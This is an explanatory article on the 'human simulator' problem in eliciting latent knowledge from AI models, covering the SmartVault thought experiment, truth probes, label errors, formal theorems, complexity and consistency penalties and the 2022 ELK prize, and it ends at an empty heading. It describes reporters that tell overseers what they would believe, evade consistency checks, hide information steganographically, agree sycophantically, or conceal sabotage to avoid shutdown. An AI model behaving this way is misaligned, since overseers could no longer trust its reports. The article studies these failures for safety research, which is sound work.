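# Human simulation as a failure of methods for eliciting what an AI model knows

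## What is a human simulator, and how does it differ from a truthful reporter?

A human simulator is a system that answers questions about the world as its human supervisor would, even when the AI model behind it has better information. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the term in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, or how to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. "Latent knowledge" is information that a model uses internally but that does not appear in its output. The report illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

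### The SmartVault

The SmartVault guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is the *predictor*, a trained model that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries the actions out. People rate samples of this forecast footage as good if the diamond is on its pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty. A model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

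The ratings depend only on what appears on the screen. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and some end with the diamond gone but the camera still showing it, because a robber has left a fake or interfered with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post about the report, describes a thief taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens. A search for good-looking footage does not rule out such a plan.

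Yet the predictor must represent the theft somewhere in its internal state. To forecast correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the robber has left with the real one, it has to represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would hold up against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and would rather not keep adding sensors. They want to use the predictor's calculation directly, so they attach a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

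Training could produce two very different reporters. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of what occupies each point in space, while the owner thinks in coarser terms, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's record and reports which of the owner's categories its position falls under. A *human simulator* ignores the record and reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the action sequence alone, which is what the owner would have believed anyway.

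Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tampers with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters disagree only when the camera is misleading, which is when the owner most needs a reporter. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they understand, so both reporters can fit the training data. If the owner uses a human simulator's answers to vet plans, any plan that would fool the owner passes, and the search again favors plans that tamper with the camera.

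### From the vault to language models

A language model is also a predictor. It learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of mostly human writing, so it gets good at saying what a writer would say next. In an example from the Astral Codex Ten post, a weak language model is asked what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers that the mirror breaks. A more capable model answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because that is how such a passage usually continues. If asked whether the superstition is true, the capable model would probably say no (this is untested in the post), which would mean it had the information but the first question did not bring it out.

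Developers then train the model further, on examples that people have written or on ratings that people give to its answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model trained to imitate people can pick up their misconceptions, and a model trained on ratings can produce errors that the raters don't notice. They doubted that larger models alone would fix this, because the problem lies in the training objective.

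*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's judgments. Someone then gives it code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. If the model has detected the bug, a direct translator answers "incorrect." A human simulator answers "correct" because the engineer would have.

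The reporter and the simulated human are less clearly defined for a language model than in the vault example. The reporter may be the model itself, after further training to answer questions, or a small separate program that reads the model's internals. The simulated evaluator need not be a person. Automated graders now supply much of the feedback in training, and Friedl and colleagues use the broader term "evaluation simulator" for a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. "Human simulator" remains the usual name, and researchers still apply the 2021 distinction to current systems. For example, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) use it to motivate a new training method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*.

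### Features, probes and salience

Much of the research on this problem looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *feature* is a pattern in those numbers that tracks some property of the text, such as whether a film review is favorable. Many features seem to be directions. If you think of the list of numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, favorable reviews lie further along one line through that space than unfavorable ones.

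A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property off the activations. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here φ is the list of activations, θ the list of weights, b a constant offset and σ the squeezing function. To train a truth probe with labels, a researcher gives the model questions with an answer attached, such as "Is 22+59=237?" followed by "Yes" and then the same question followed by "No," and records the activations. The researcher then adjusts θ and b, leaving the model unchanged, until p is high for the true versions and low for the false ones.

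Probes of this kind can be more accurate than the model's own answers. Burns and colleagues tested models that were current in 2022 on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five of the models, probes trained on labeled examples reached 83.7% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' direct outputs. Some of that gap may come from the labels, which specify the task exactly. But a probe this simple cannot do much reasoning, so most of what it used must already have been in the activations.

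A *truth feature* would be a pattern that tracks whether the model takes a statement to be true. A *simulator feature* would be a pattern that tracks whether a person would call the statement true. On "Are cats mammals?" they coincide, as they do on anything that people reliably get right, and a probe with high accuracy on such questions could be reading either one. (Whether a given model contains both is something experiments have to settle.)

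Whether a method finds the human simulator or the truthful reporter depends partly on *salience*, meaning how prominent a feature is inside the model and so how readily a method with few or no labels picks it up. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives an example with no salience at all. The researchers imagined someone who loves poems about the sun and built a data set in which any poem containing the word "sun" counted as better. They asked language models only to judge which poem was better. Without labels, the method they were testing could not recover the preference, because the models' notion of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

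The worrying case is the opposite one, where an unwanted feature is more prominent than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) names human beliefs as one candidate, along with political leaning and sentiment. Language models get a great deal of practice predicting what people believe. If that left a model with a strong feature for human beliefs and a weak one for truth, a method that picks out the most prominent pattern would return a human simulator, which would appear to succeed on every question that people could check.

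### Ignorance, lying and simulation

A human simulator gives wrong answers, but so does a model that never learned the fact in question. Friedl and colleagues separate the cases with two definitions. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it is the answer that the system's own picture of the world makes most probable. Write Y for the thing someone asks about and Pr for the probabilities in the system's picture. The answer y is then honest when

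Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | what the system observes)

for every alternative y′. Their example is a weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but none of sunshine. Suppose the measurements suggest a clear day, the system answers that the sun shone, and in fact the sky was overcast. The answer is honest and false. A direct translator makes mistakes of exactly this kind, because it can pass on only what the predictor has worked out. "Truthful reporter" is in that sense a loose name for it, and "honest reporter" would be stricter.

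A human simulator fails where the model has the right answer and the person would not. This can happen even when the model and the person receive the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the raw points, but the drone's AI system can infer the size and distance of objects from them.

An experiment by Harris and colleagues illustrates how human simulation differs from ignorance. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, one-digit additions with a user's proposed answer and had it judge whether the answer was correct. Before training, it accepted 47.4% of the wrong answers. They then trained copies of it with a label in each prompt that stated how readily the evaluator rewarded agreement. When the label described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a setting absent from training,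 the copies accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average. The rate rose when the label described evaluators who were easier to sway. In three of the nine training runs, the model never stopped habitually agreeing. But in the runs that worked, the same model rejected a wrong sum for one evaluator and accepted it for another, so an inability to add cannot explain why it accepted wrong answers.

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a model to "know" something, a notion that is open to philosophical objections. They consider only clear cases, in which the question is about something concrete in the outside world, the competing answers are very different, and some part of the model's computation tracks the right answer and improves the model's predictions by doing so. The SmartVault predictor is one such case, because it would predict the wrong footage if it did not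 track the tampering.

A human simulator also differs from a strategic liar, which has an aim that someone's false belief would serve, as when an AI system conceals sabotage so that nobody shuts it down. A human simulator needs no such aim. It reports a diamond because a person watching the footage would report one, and it gains nothing from the theft. Friedl and colleagues note that some AI agents may have incentives to deceive people, and that otherwise benign systems may still fail to carry honest behavior over to new questions. A liar's false answers should cluster where they help the liar, while a human simulator's should appear wherever people would be mistaken, including cases where the mistake benefits no one. A search for hostile intent could therefore miss a system whose answers mislead people.

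The problem has become more pressing as AI systems produce work that hardly anyone can check. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, is well defined. The written version runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). A computer can check whether the formal proof is valid. The committee wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that the hard part was establishing whether the theorem proved was the theorem announced. The first formal statement was slightly too weak, and the committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. Suppose someone outside the committee had asked an AI model whether that first statement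 was strong enough. A direct translator would have passed on the model's own assessment. A human simulator would have given the verdict the questioner was likely to reach unaided, which would probably have been wrong, because very few questioners could have spotted the weakness.

Researchers have proposed many ways to draw out what a model knows, including penalties meant to discourage simulation, searches for logically consistent answers, and probes trained on easy facts. High accuracy on checkable questions is not enough to recommend any of these methods, because a human simulator can score just as well on them. Each method should also be judged on whether it tends to find a truthful reporter or a human simulator.

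## Why does training on correct answers not rule out the simulator?

The obvious way to train a truthful reporter is to ask it questions that people can answer, reward correct answers, and hope that it stays truthful on questions too hard for people to check. Researchers call this hope *easy-to-hard generalization*. Christiano and colleagues used this approach as their baseline. In their version, a weak AI system operates the SmartVault, so people can spot every theft and every attempt to tamper with the camera, and label the results. Christiano and colleagues thought the approach plausible at first sight because the predictor already has to infer what is happening, and putting that into words might be the most natural way to answer.

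A label is a person's judgment of a video and an action sequence. Training compares the reporter's answers with those judgments and computes a *loss*, a number that grows with the disagreement. *Gradient descent* then adjusts the reporter in small steps to reduce the loss. When the person gets a question right, their answer is the true answer, so a direct translator and a human simulator both match the label. If that holds for every training question, the two have identical loss, and more questions of the same kind won't separate them. The result of gradient descent then depends on other things, such as how the reporter is built and which of the two is easier to reach from its starting point. Christiano and colleagues did not claim to know the outcome.

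### What wrong labels do

The tie holds only if the labels are perfect. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the diamond is in the vault and gets 20 wrong because, in those videos, a thief has left a glass copy that the supervisor mistakes for the diamond. Later the system faces 100 hard questions, and the supervisor is fooled on every one. Assume the predictor always has the correct answer and the human simulator copies the supervisor exactly.

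| Questions | Scored against | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in training, if no label were wrong | The labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 in training, 20 labels wrong | The labels | 980 | 1,000 |
| The same 1,000 | The truth | 1,000 | 980 |
| 100 hard questions | The truth | 100 | 0 |
| The same 100 | The supervisor's opinion | 0 | 100 |

The direct translator answers every question correctly but does worse in training. How much worse depends on the loss function. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the reporter gave to the label. If each reporter puts 99% on its answer, the simulator's average loss is about 0.01 and the translator's is about 0.10. Nine-tenths of the translator's loss comes from the 20 wrong labels.

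Errors have this effect only if they are predictable. If the supervisor had pressed the wrong key 20 times at random, a simulator could not have predicted these errors, so both reporters would match 980 labels and be tied again. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes from systematic ones for this reason.

A model can sometimes learn the truth despite bad labels. Harris and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, so if the truth is the simplest way for a model to explain most labels, it may learn the truth and leave some mistakes unfitted. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels do correct some of its errors. Systematic errors are harder to avoid learning because they are often simple too. For example, "agree with the user" is a short rule that can account for a great many human ratings.

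Harris and colleagues leave such errors in the data and describe the evaluator who made them. They tested this on political writing as well as arithmetic, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on responses written from four slanted editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the position. They then prompted the model with the label "UNBIASED," which had not appeared in training. An automated grader scored its responses at 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% for a copy trained on the same responses without labels. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%. The labels therefore prevented just under half of the drop in even-handedness.

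Christiano and colleagues proposed several ways to reduce errors in the training data. The loss could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, so that arbitrary choices of wording no longer count as errors. An AI critic could point out how a confident human judgment might be mistaken. Developers could also look for the few training examples with an outsized influence on the reporter's answers to confusing questions, and relabel or discard them. If training the reporter takes a billion labels and none may be wrong, the error rate has to be about one in a billion, which they thought might be achievable with enough care. If it takes only 10,000 labels, a rate well below one in 10,000 is enough.

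They report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected label errors to cause trouble once systems became powerful enough. They gave the issue lower priority because perfect labels would only restore the tie between the simulator and the direct translator. A method that favored the direct translator when the labels were perfect would presumably still do so if a few labels were wrong.

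### Three attempts at better data

Christiano and colleagues tested training methods on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. That situation has to be possible but need not be likely, so a win for the breaker shows that the method can fail but not how often it would.

In the game, the predictor and the human are each assumed to reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables, such as "Is the diamond in the room?" or "What is the voltage on this wire?", with links that show which variables depend on which. Given the observed values of some variables, the network yields probabilities for the rest. A human simulator feeds the footage and the actions into the human's network and reads off the answer.

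The builder first proposes having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the other people watching. The operator, who knows the trick, supplies the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the question wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

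The breaker answers with a better simulator that reasons as a very thorough human observer would and checks for all hundred weaknesses. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the two are tied again. Later the SmartVault's own AI system finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulator can't find that fact in the human's network, however thoroughly it searches, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

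If the gap lies in what people understand, AI systems could help them understand more. Researchers have proposed ways to do this safely, mostly by breaking a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to judge. One is *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods work. An assisted human can then devise and label tricks that a simulator of the unassisted human would get wrong.

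The breaker replies that the predictor gains its knowledge through gradient descent and the human through assisted inquiry, and nobody has shown that the two processes produce the same knowledge with the same resources. For example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They want a method that takes few resources beyond those needed to train the predictor, since otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it. Within that limit, the best-informed human may still know less than the predictor, and a simulator of that human passes every training question.

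The builder's last proposal is *imitative generalization*, which uses gradient descent to improve the human's understanding of the world directly. For each possible change to the human's network, a trained model forecasts the predictions that a person with AI help would make after adopting it. The search selects the change that gives the best predictions, with a penalty on changes that the person finds improbable. A person then uses the improved network to operate the vault and label what happened. In principle, this person can know as much as gradient descent could have found with the same resources, so a simulator of ordinary human science no longer fits the labels.

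### Ontology mismatch

The proposal works only if the improved network keeps the variables that people ask about. For example, it might add a better account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" in place. But the network that predicts best may have no such variables, and a person using it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" This problem is called *ontology mismatch*, where an ontology is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world.

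In the textbook mismatch between a model's concepts and people's, the model works with atoms where people think of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues thought this case was useful for examples but not very likely. A model could also work at a higher level than people do, for example by forecasting societies from principles about the spread of ideas without representing what any individual believes. The researchers worried most about a model whose internal structures match no human concept at any level and have no short explanation. It would be hard to tell whether such a model's sentences described its own picture of the world or only predicted what a person would say.

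They did not think this was hopeless. People could watch the predictor's network run and might eventually see which parts correspond to diamonds, much as someone with the source code of a simulated world could learn to find the people in it. Once found, the correspondence might be obvious. But they wanted a procedure for recognizing it in any network, and an ordinary search for a reporter that gives good answers could again find a human simulator.

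*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a correspondence exists. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can be sure that its variable is computable from the other's, whatever the other's is, if and only if its variable accounts for everything the separate observations have in common and can be worked out from each observation alone. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about one chunk from the details of another.

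If "the diamond is in the room" is a variable of this kind, then a predictor that fits the conditions must contain enough information to determine it, however alien its concepts are. Wentworth and Lorell also note that concepts seem to converge a good deal in practice. Children learn words from a handful of examples, and researchers find many recognizable concepts inside neural networks. This makes the messy case look less likely than it did in 2021. But even if a translation exists, training may still produce the simulator. The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the relevant observations. This is a demanding condition for a human and a predictor built to forecast better than humans do.

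### The argument as a theorem

Friedl and colleagues turned the informal argument into mathematics. They describe a training setup as a diagram whose arrows show cause and effect. Its variables include facts about the world, the AI system's answer and the system's reward. A variable is *observable* to a person or system that has direct access to it when making a decision, and *latent* otherwise. Neptune was latent for astronomers who had inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. Eliciting latent knowledge concerns variables that are latent for whoever asks the question. Developers can't reward an answer according to a fact they don't observe, so no arrow runs directly from such a fact to the reward.

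They also show when honesty and truthfulness coincide. An honest answer can be false because the system lacks information, as with the weather reporter, or because it misjudges the information it has, as with a soccer referee who wrongly suspects flawless linesmen of taking bribes. If a system has enough information and is capable enough to use it, its best guess is always correct, so the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones (Theorem 4.1). Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a way to get an honest system.

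Their code-checking example shows where this breaks down. Let Y be whether a piece of code is correct, D the model's answer, and E the human engineer's verdict. The engineer can reward only agreement with the verdict:

reward = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise.

Theorem 5.1 covers engineers who make *learnable* mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, on some training question, the most probable value of Y given the model's observations differs from the most probable value of E. The answer that gets the reward is then the value of E, so every model that maximizes expected reward answers that question dishonestly, as in the case of the glass diamond.

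Theorem 5.2 assumes that the engineer judges every training example correctly but would misjudge some code outside the training set, such as code with a deliberately hidden bug. During training, a model that says whether the code is correct gives the same answers as the evaluation simulator, which says what the engineer would say, so both earn the same reward. Their answers differ on the code with the hidden bug. The theorem concludes that a training strategy that is indifferent between all models that do perfectly in training may produce the evaluation simulator.

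### What the theorems allow

Theorem 5.2 shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. Most of this conclusion follows from the premise that the training strategy is indifferent between models with perfect training records. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The proof then shows that the simulator is one of the models with a perfect record. The paper's abstract describes the result more broadly, as ruling out any guarantee of honesty from feedback on behavior alone, but a strategy can use only such feedback and still have a built-in bias toward honest models. If developers could establish that bias, the theorem would not apply to them. An unproven bias might still produce an honest model, but they could not count on it. Much of the later work looks for such a bias, for instance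 by penalizing reporters that are complex or slow.

Theorem 5.1 has the more alarming conclusion but applies more narrowly. It covers only models that earn the maximum reward, which actual training does not reach. In the invented example, the direct translator loses 2% of the reward, so a moderate bias toward honesty could outweigh the loss. The proof also applies only to the model's behavior on the training distributions. A model could still earn the maximum reward if it copied the engineer on the kind of bug that the engineer missed in training and reported what it had found in all other cases.

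Neither theorem covers feedback that draws on the model's internals. If developers could read the model's own estimate of Y, they could reward answers that match it, and the simulator would no longer score perfectly. That estimate is hard to read because a probe trained on the engineer's labels could fit them equally well by finding the model's estimate of Y or its prediction of the engineer's label.

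Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers share one set of variables. This excludes ontology mismatch and makes their setting easier than the one Christiano and colleagues had in mind, but training can still produce the simulator.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability of statements and separates two kinds of statement in its training data. Ordinary text enters the data as a record that a certain source asserted X. The plain form "X" is for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses. Whenever the data contain an assertion of X, training must also consider "X is true" as one possible explanation for the assertion.

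In the vault example, this approach would turn the 20 wrong labels into 20 accurate records of what the supervisor said. A system could predict those records perfectly and still assign a low probability to the diamond being there, so label errors would no longer count against honesty. The tie between honesty and simulation is harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be the better explanations, because a single fact can account for what many separate sources say. They present this as a premise for experiments to check, and they say their guarantees do not cover the full problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The premise looks weakest where people share a misconception, because "people believe X" then explains their agreement about as simply as "X is true." Only direct evidence about X could distinguish the two explanations.

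## Can a penalty on complexity, computation or inconsistency favor honest reporting?

If a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answer to every training question, developers can still tell them apart by something other than their answers. One may need fewer parameters, for example, or run faster. A *regularizer* turns such a difference into a penalty and adds it to the loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

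The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. With perfect labels the two reporters have the same answer loss, so even a small λ favors the one with the lower penalty. With imperfect labels the simulator can have the lower answer loss, so the translator's penalty must be lower by enough to make up the difference. In the example of the 20 glass diamonds, the simulator's average loss was lower by about 0.09, so the translator's penalty would have to be lower by enough that the difference, multiplied by λ, exceeds that.

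Christiano and colleagues considered five penalties. For each, they found a situation where the human simulator would score better than the direct translator, though some of those situations are much more contrived than others.

### Complexity and computation time

A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, including people's concepts, the relationships between them and a procedure for drawing conclusions. A direct translator needs only a rule for each concept that specifies which states of the predictor count as "diamond" or "robber." The translator ought to be simpler, so developers could favor it by penalizing complexity, measured, for example, by the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. They could also train a separate reporter for the single question "Is the diamond in the room?" The translator would then need very few rules, while the simulator would still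 need most of its model of the human.

The breaker replies that the simulator's size depends only on the human, while the translator's size grows with the predictor. If a predictor represents the world as fundamental fields, the translator has to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and then bodies to say how many people are in a room. With enough layers, the translation for even one question could be longer than a complete model of human reasoning.

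Christiano and colleagues worked this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to three fixed rules. Suppose people lived in this world and could see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They would infer objects from patterns in the counts, such as a small object that drifts diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The simulator stores only how the objects behave. That description grows more slowly with object size, so the simulator is shorter if the objects are large enough.

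A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat. The simulator has to reason through the human's network to answer even one question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The lookup could be slow in a predictor with 10 trillion variables, but a larger predictor has also done more of the reasoning in advance, which the translator can reuse.

To construct a counterexample to this penalty, the breaker has to assume that the training questions involve only easy inferences. The simulator then needs a modest, fixed amount of computation, and translation from a big enough predictor needs more. Not all harder questions would help, since neither reporter could decipher an encrypted message, for example. Developers would need questions that take a lot of work to answer by human reasoning but very little for a system that already knows what happened. Christiano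 and colleagues could not rule out a data set like that, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

### How the reporter uses the predictor

The predictor computes the forecast footage last. A human simulator needs that footage, while a direct translator can read the variables for the diamond, which come earlier. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for relying on late, or "downstream," variables. The penalty would be the computation the predictor needed to produce whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation. Suppose a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips on camera long afterwards. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines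 what a viewer will believe.

In the counterexample, a very competent robber first rigs the camera to always show a safe diamond, and will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that the viewer will think the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be stolen. A reporter asked whether the diamond will stay could save time by answering "Yes" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will stay or the viewer will think it has. If this shortcut saves computation on some training questions, the penalty favors it, and the reporter will miss this kind of theft.

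Another proposed penalty is higher for reporters that work with more predictors. A translator depends on the internals of a particular predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, a test that would mean nothing in a predictor with different internals. The simulator uses only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. The proposed penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works with. Using base 2, a reporter that works with 8 predictors gets a penalty of 3, and one that works with 1,024 gets 10. Nobody could count the predictors directly, so Christiano and colleagues suggested estimating the number from how easily a search finds a simpler predictor that also works with the reporter.

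A simulator can escape this penalty by storing a description of the real predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it is attached to a different one. It then works with exactly one predictor and gets the best possible score. The stored description adds parameters, so a complexity penalty would count against it, but only slightly if the description is short. Even a complicated predictor could have a short description. For example, a simulation of physics could have an enormous number of variables and still follow from a few laws.

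### The "look consistent game"

The last penalty is for inconsistency among a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes but is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably simulating a human.

A subtler check looks at correlations. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, an innocuous-looking feature of an action sequence, call it X, is the first step in corrupting the camera. It could be repeated access to one location in memory. The predictor knows that tampering follows X 49% of the time, whereas a person would guess 1%. Both put the chance that the SmartVault stops the robber at 1%. Given X, the predictor therefore forecasts a safe-looking diamond about half the time. The simulator has to explain that footage using the person's estimates, which make tampering and a successful defense equally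 likely, so it gives each explanation half the time. Here is what each reporter says when X is present:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

The simulator hardly ever reports both tampering and safety because it treats them as competing explanations of the footage. In the vault, both can be true at once. The negative correlation between the simulator's answers comes from inferring events from the footage with the wrong estimates, and a penalty on such correlations would favor the translator.

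A dishonest reporter's answers then have to be plausible on each question and also consistent with each other under every check that people can run. Christiano and colleagues call this the "look consistent game." There are vastly many possible inputs, and the reporter can't predict which ones people will compare, so answering honestly might be the easiest way to pass the checks.

They nevertheless suspected that a dishonest strategy exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would determine the truth, and people usually need other assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. In the vault example, a reporter could start from the simulator's answers, look for places where simulation produces a suspicious correlation, and adjust the answers to cancel it. To do that, it has to know in which direction the person is wrong about X, which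 might require running the huge predictor many times. But a medium-sized model could be good enough. If it were twice the size of the human's model and the predictor were a trillion times that size, the reporter could run the medium-sized model repeatedly with almost no computation compared with translation.

The researchers described this argument as far from watertight. Some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage in computation.

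### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to propose better methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive the counterexamples already published. The organizers then looked for new counterexamples.

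The human simulator's answers depend only on the footage and the actions, so one popular idea was to reward a reporter if its answers also change with the rest of the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can use that state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a random choice. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, then uses the seed to pick one. Its answers vary and are all plausible, but its choice among them doesn't depend on what happened.

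To rule this out, many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for variation that is useful. They would train a second AI model to do something with the reporter's answers, most often to guess the predictor's activations, and reward the reporter when the second model succeeded. A model with limited computing power would struggle to make use of a random choice. The danger is *steganography*, hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. A reporter could encode information in its choice of synonyms, or in its answers to questions that people cannot settle. Developers could allow only short fixed answers and check them against each other, but this would leave some facts unconstrained, such as events on the dark side of the moon, an extreme example the Alignment Research Center mentions. Developers could leave out such irrelevant questions. But when tampering is possible, the footage also doesn't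 settle whether it occurred, and a reporter might answer that question in whichever way encodes the most information. The organizers gave these proposals prizes because the counterexample needs the extra assumption that the reporter can do the encoding efficiently.

Sam Marks proposed a penalty on abrupt changes. For example, a robber might commit a series of thefts, each time putting a screen in front of the camera, which takes one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe." So developers could penalize reporters that change their answers sharply when the predictor's activations have barely changed. This works only if similar activations stand for similar situations. If a predictor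 stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change the activations but would greatly change what they represent.

Abram Demski suggested using the reporter to edit the predictor. Developers would find the smallest edit to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer from "the diamond is here" to "the diamond is gone," rerun the later computation, and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by checking one small part of the predictor's state. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has edited it, the reporter simulates a human who imagines that the diamond is gone. Editing that part would then be the smallest edit available, and the reporter's other answers would all make sense.

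Other entrants wanted to train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and to penalize only the complexity of each update to the reporter. The direct translator may well be the simplest reporter for a weak predictor, and updating it should then add less complexity than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that this resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers, that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest. The plan can fail if the predictor acquires a new way of predicting. For example, a Game of Life predictor might track individual cells at first and later track whole objects. The translator would then have to learn to translate the new representation, and using a human simulator for that part could add less complexity. The resulting reporter would be honest about some facts and not others, depending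 on how the predictor represented them. Testers could find it reliable on one set of questions and not realize that it was dishonest on others.

One proposal was to change the training data instead of adding a penalty. The idea was to train a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, tag each judgment with the evaluator's place in the sequence, and then ask for the judgment of an evaluator beyond the end. The Alignment Research Center worried that the model would learn what each real evaluator would say and behave badly when given a tag that no real evaluator could have produced. Harris and colleagues later used similar labels with real models in an experiment on one-digit sums, but that doesn't settle the matter, because people can check such sums.

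### What a counterexample proves

The builder can ask the breaker for more detail about a situation and object if it is inconsistent, but the situation only has to be possible. The counterexamples therefore show that none of these penalties is guaranteed to work for arbitrarily capable predictors, but not that any of them fails in practice. For example, the complexity penalty fails only if the translation is longer than a model of human reasoning, and nobody has shown this for any actual system.

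Christiano and colleagues used such a demanding test partly because a method that works on a system as capable as a human might stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning. The test also let them examine many methods on paper in the time one experiment would take. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

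They also said that if they had to use a powerful system without much preparation, they would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of the penalties, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter mentioned tampering. A single direct translator in the group would be enough to catch a problem. This works only if training doesn't reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other. They thought the approach might plausibly work for a predictor that simply reasons with unfamiliar concepts, but expected that it would almost certainly fail for large models that run their own search or learning processes internally.

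A brief search of work published since 2024 found no test of these penalties on a language model. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues offered no solution of their own but called for benchmarks and for methods that use a model's internals to provide feedback.

### How simply does a model represent the truth?

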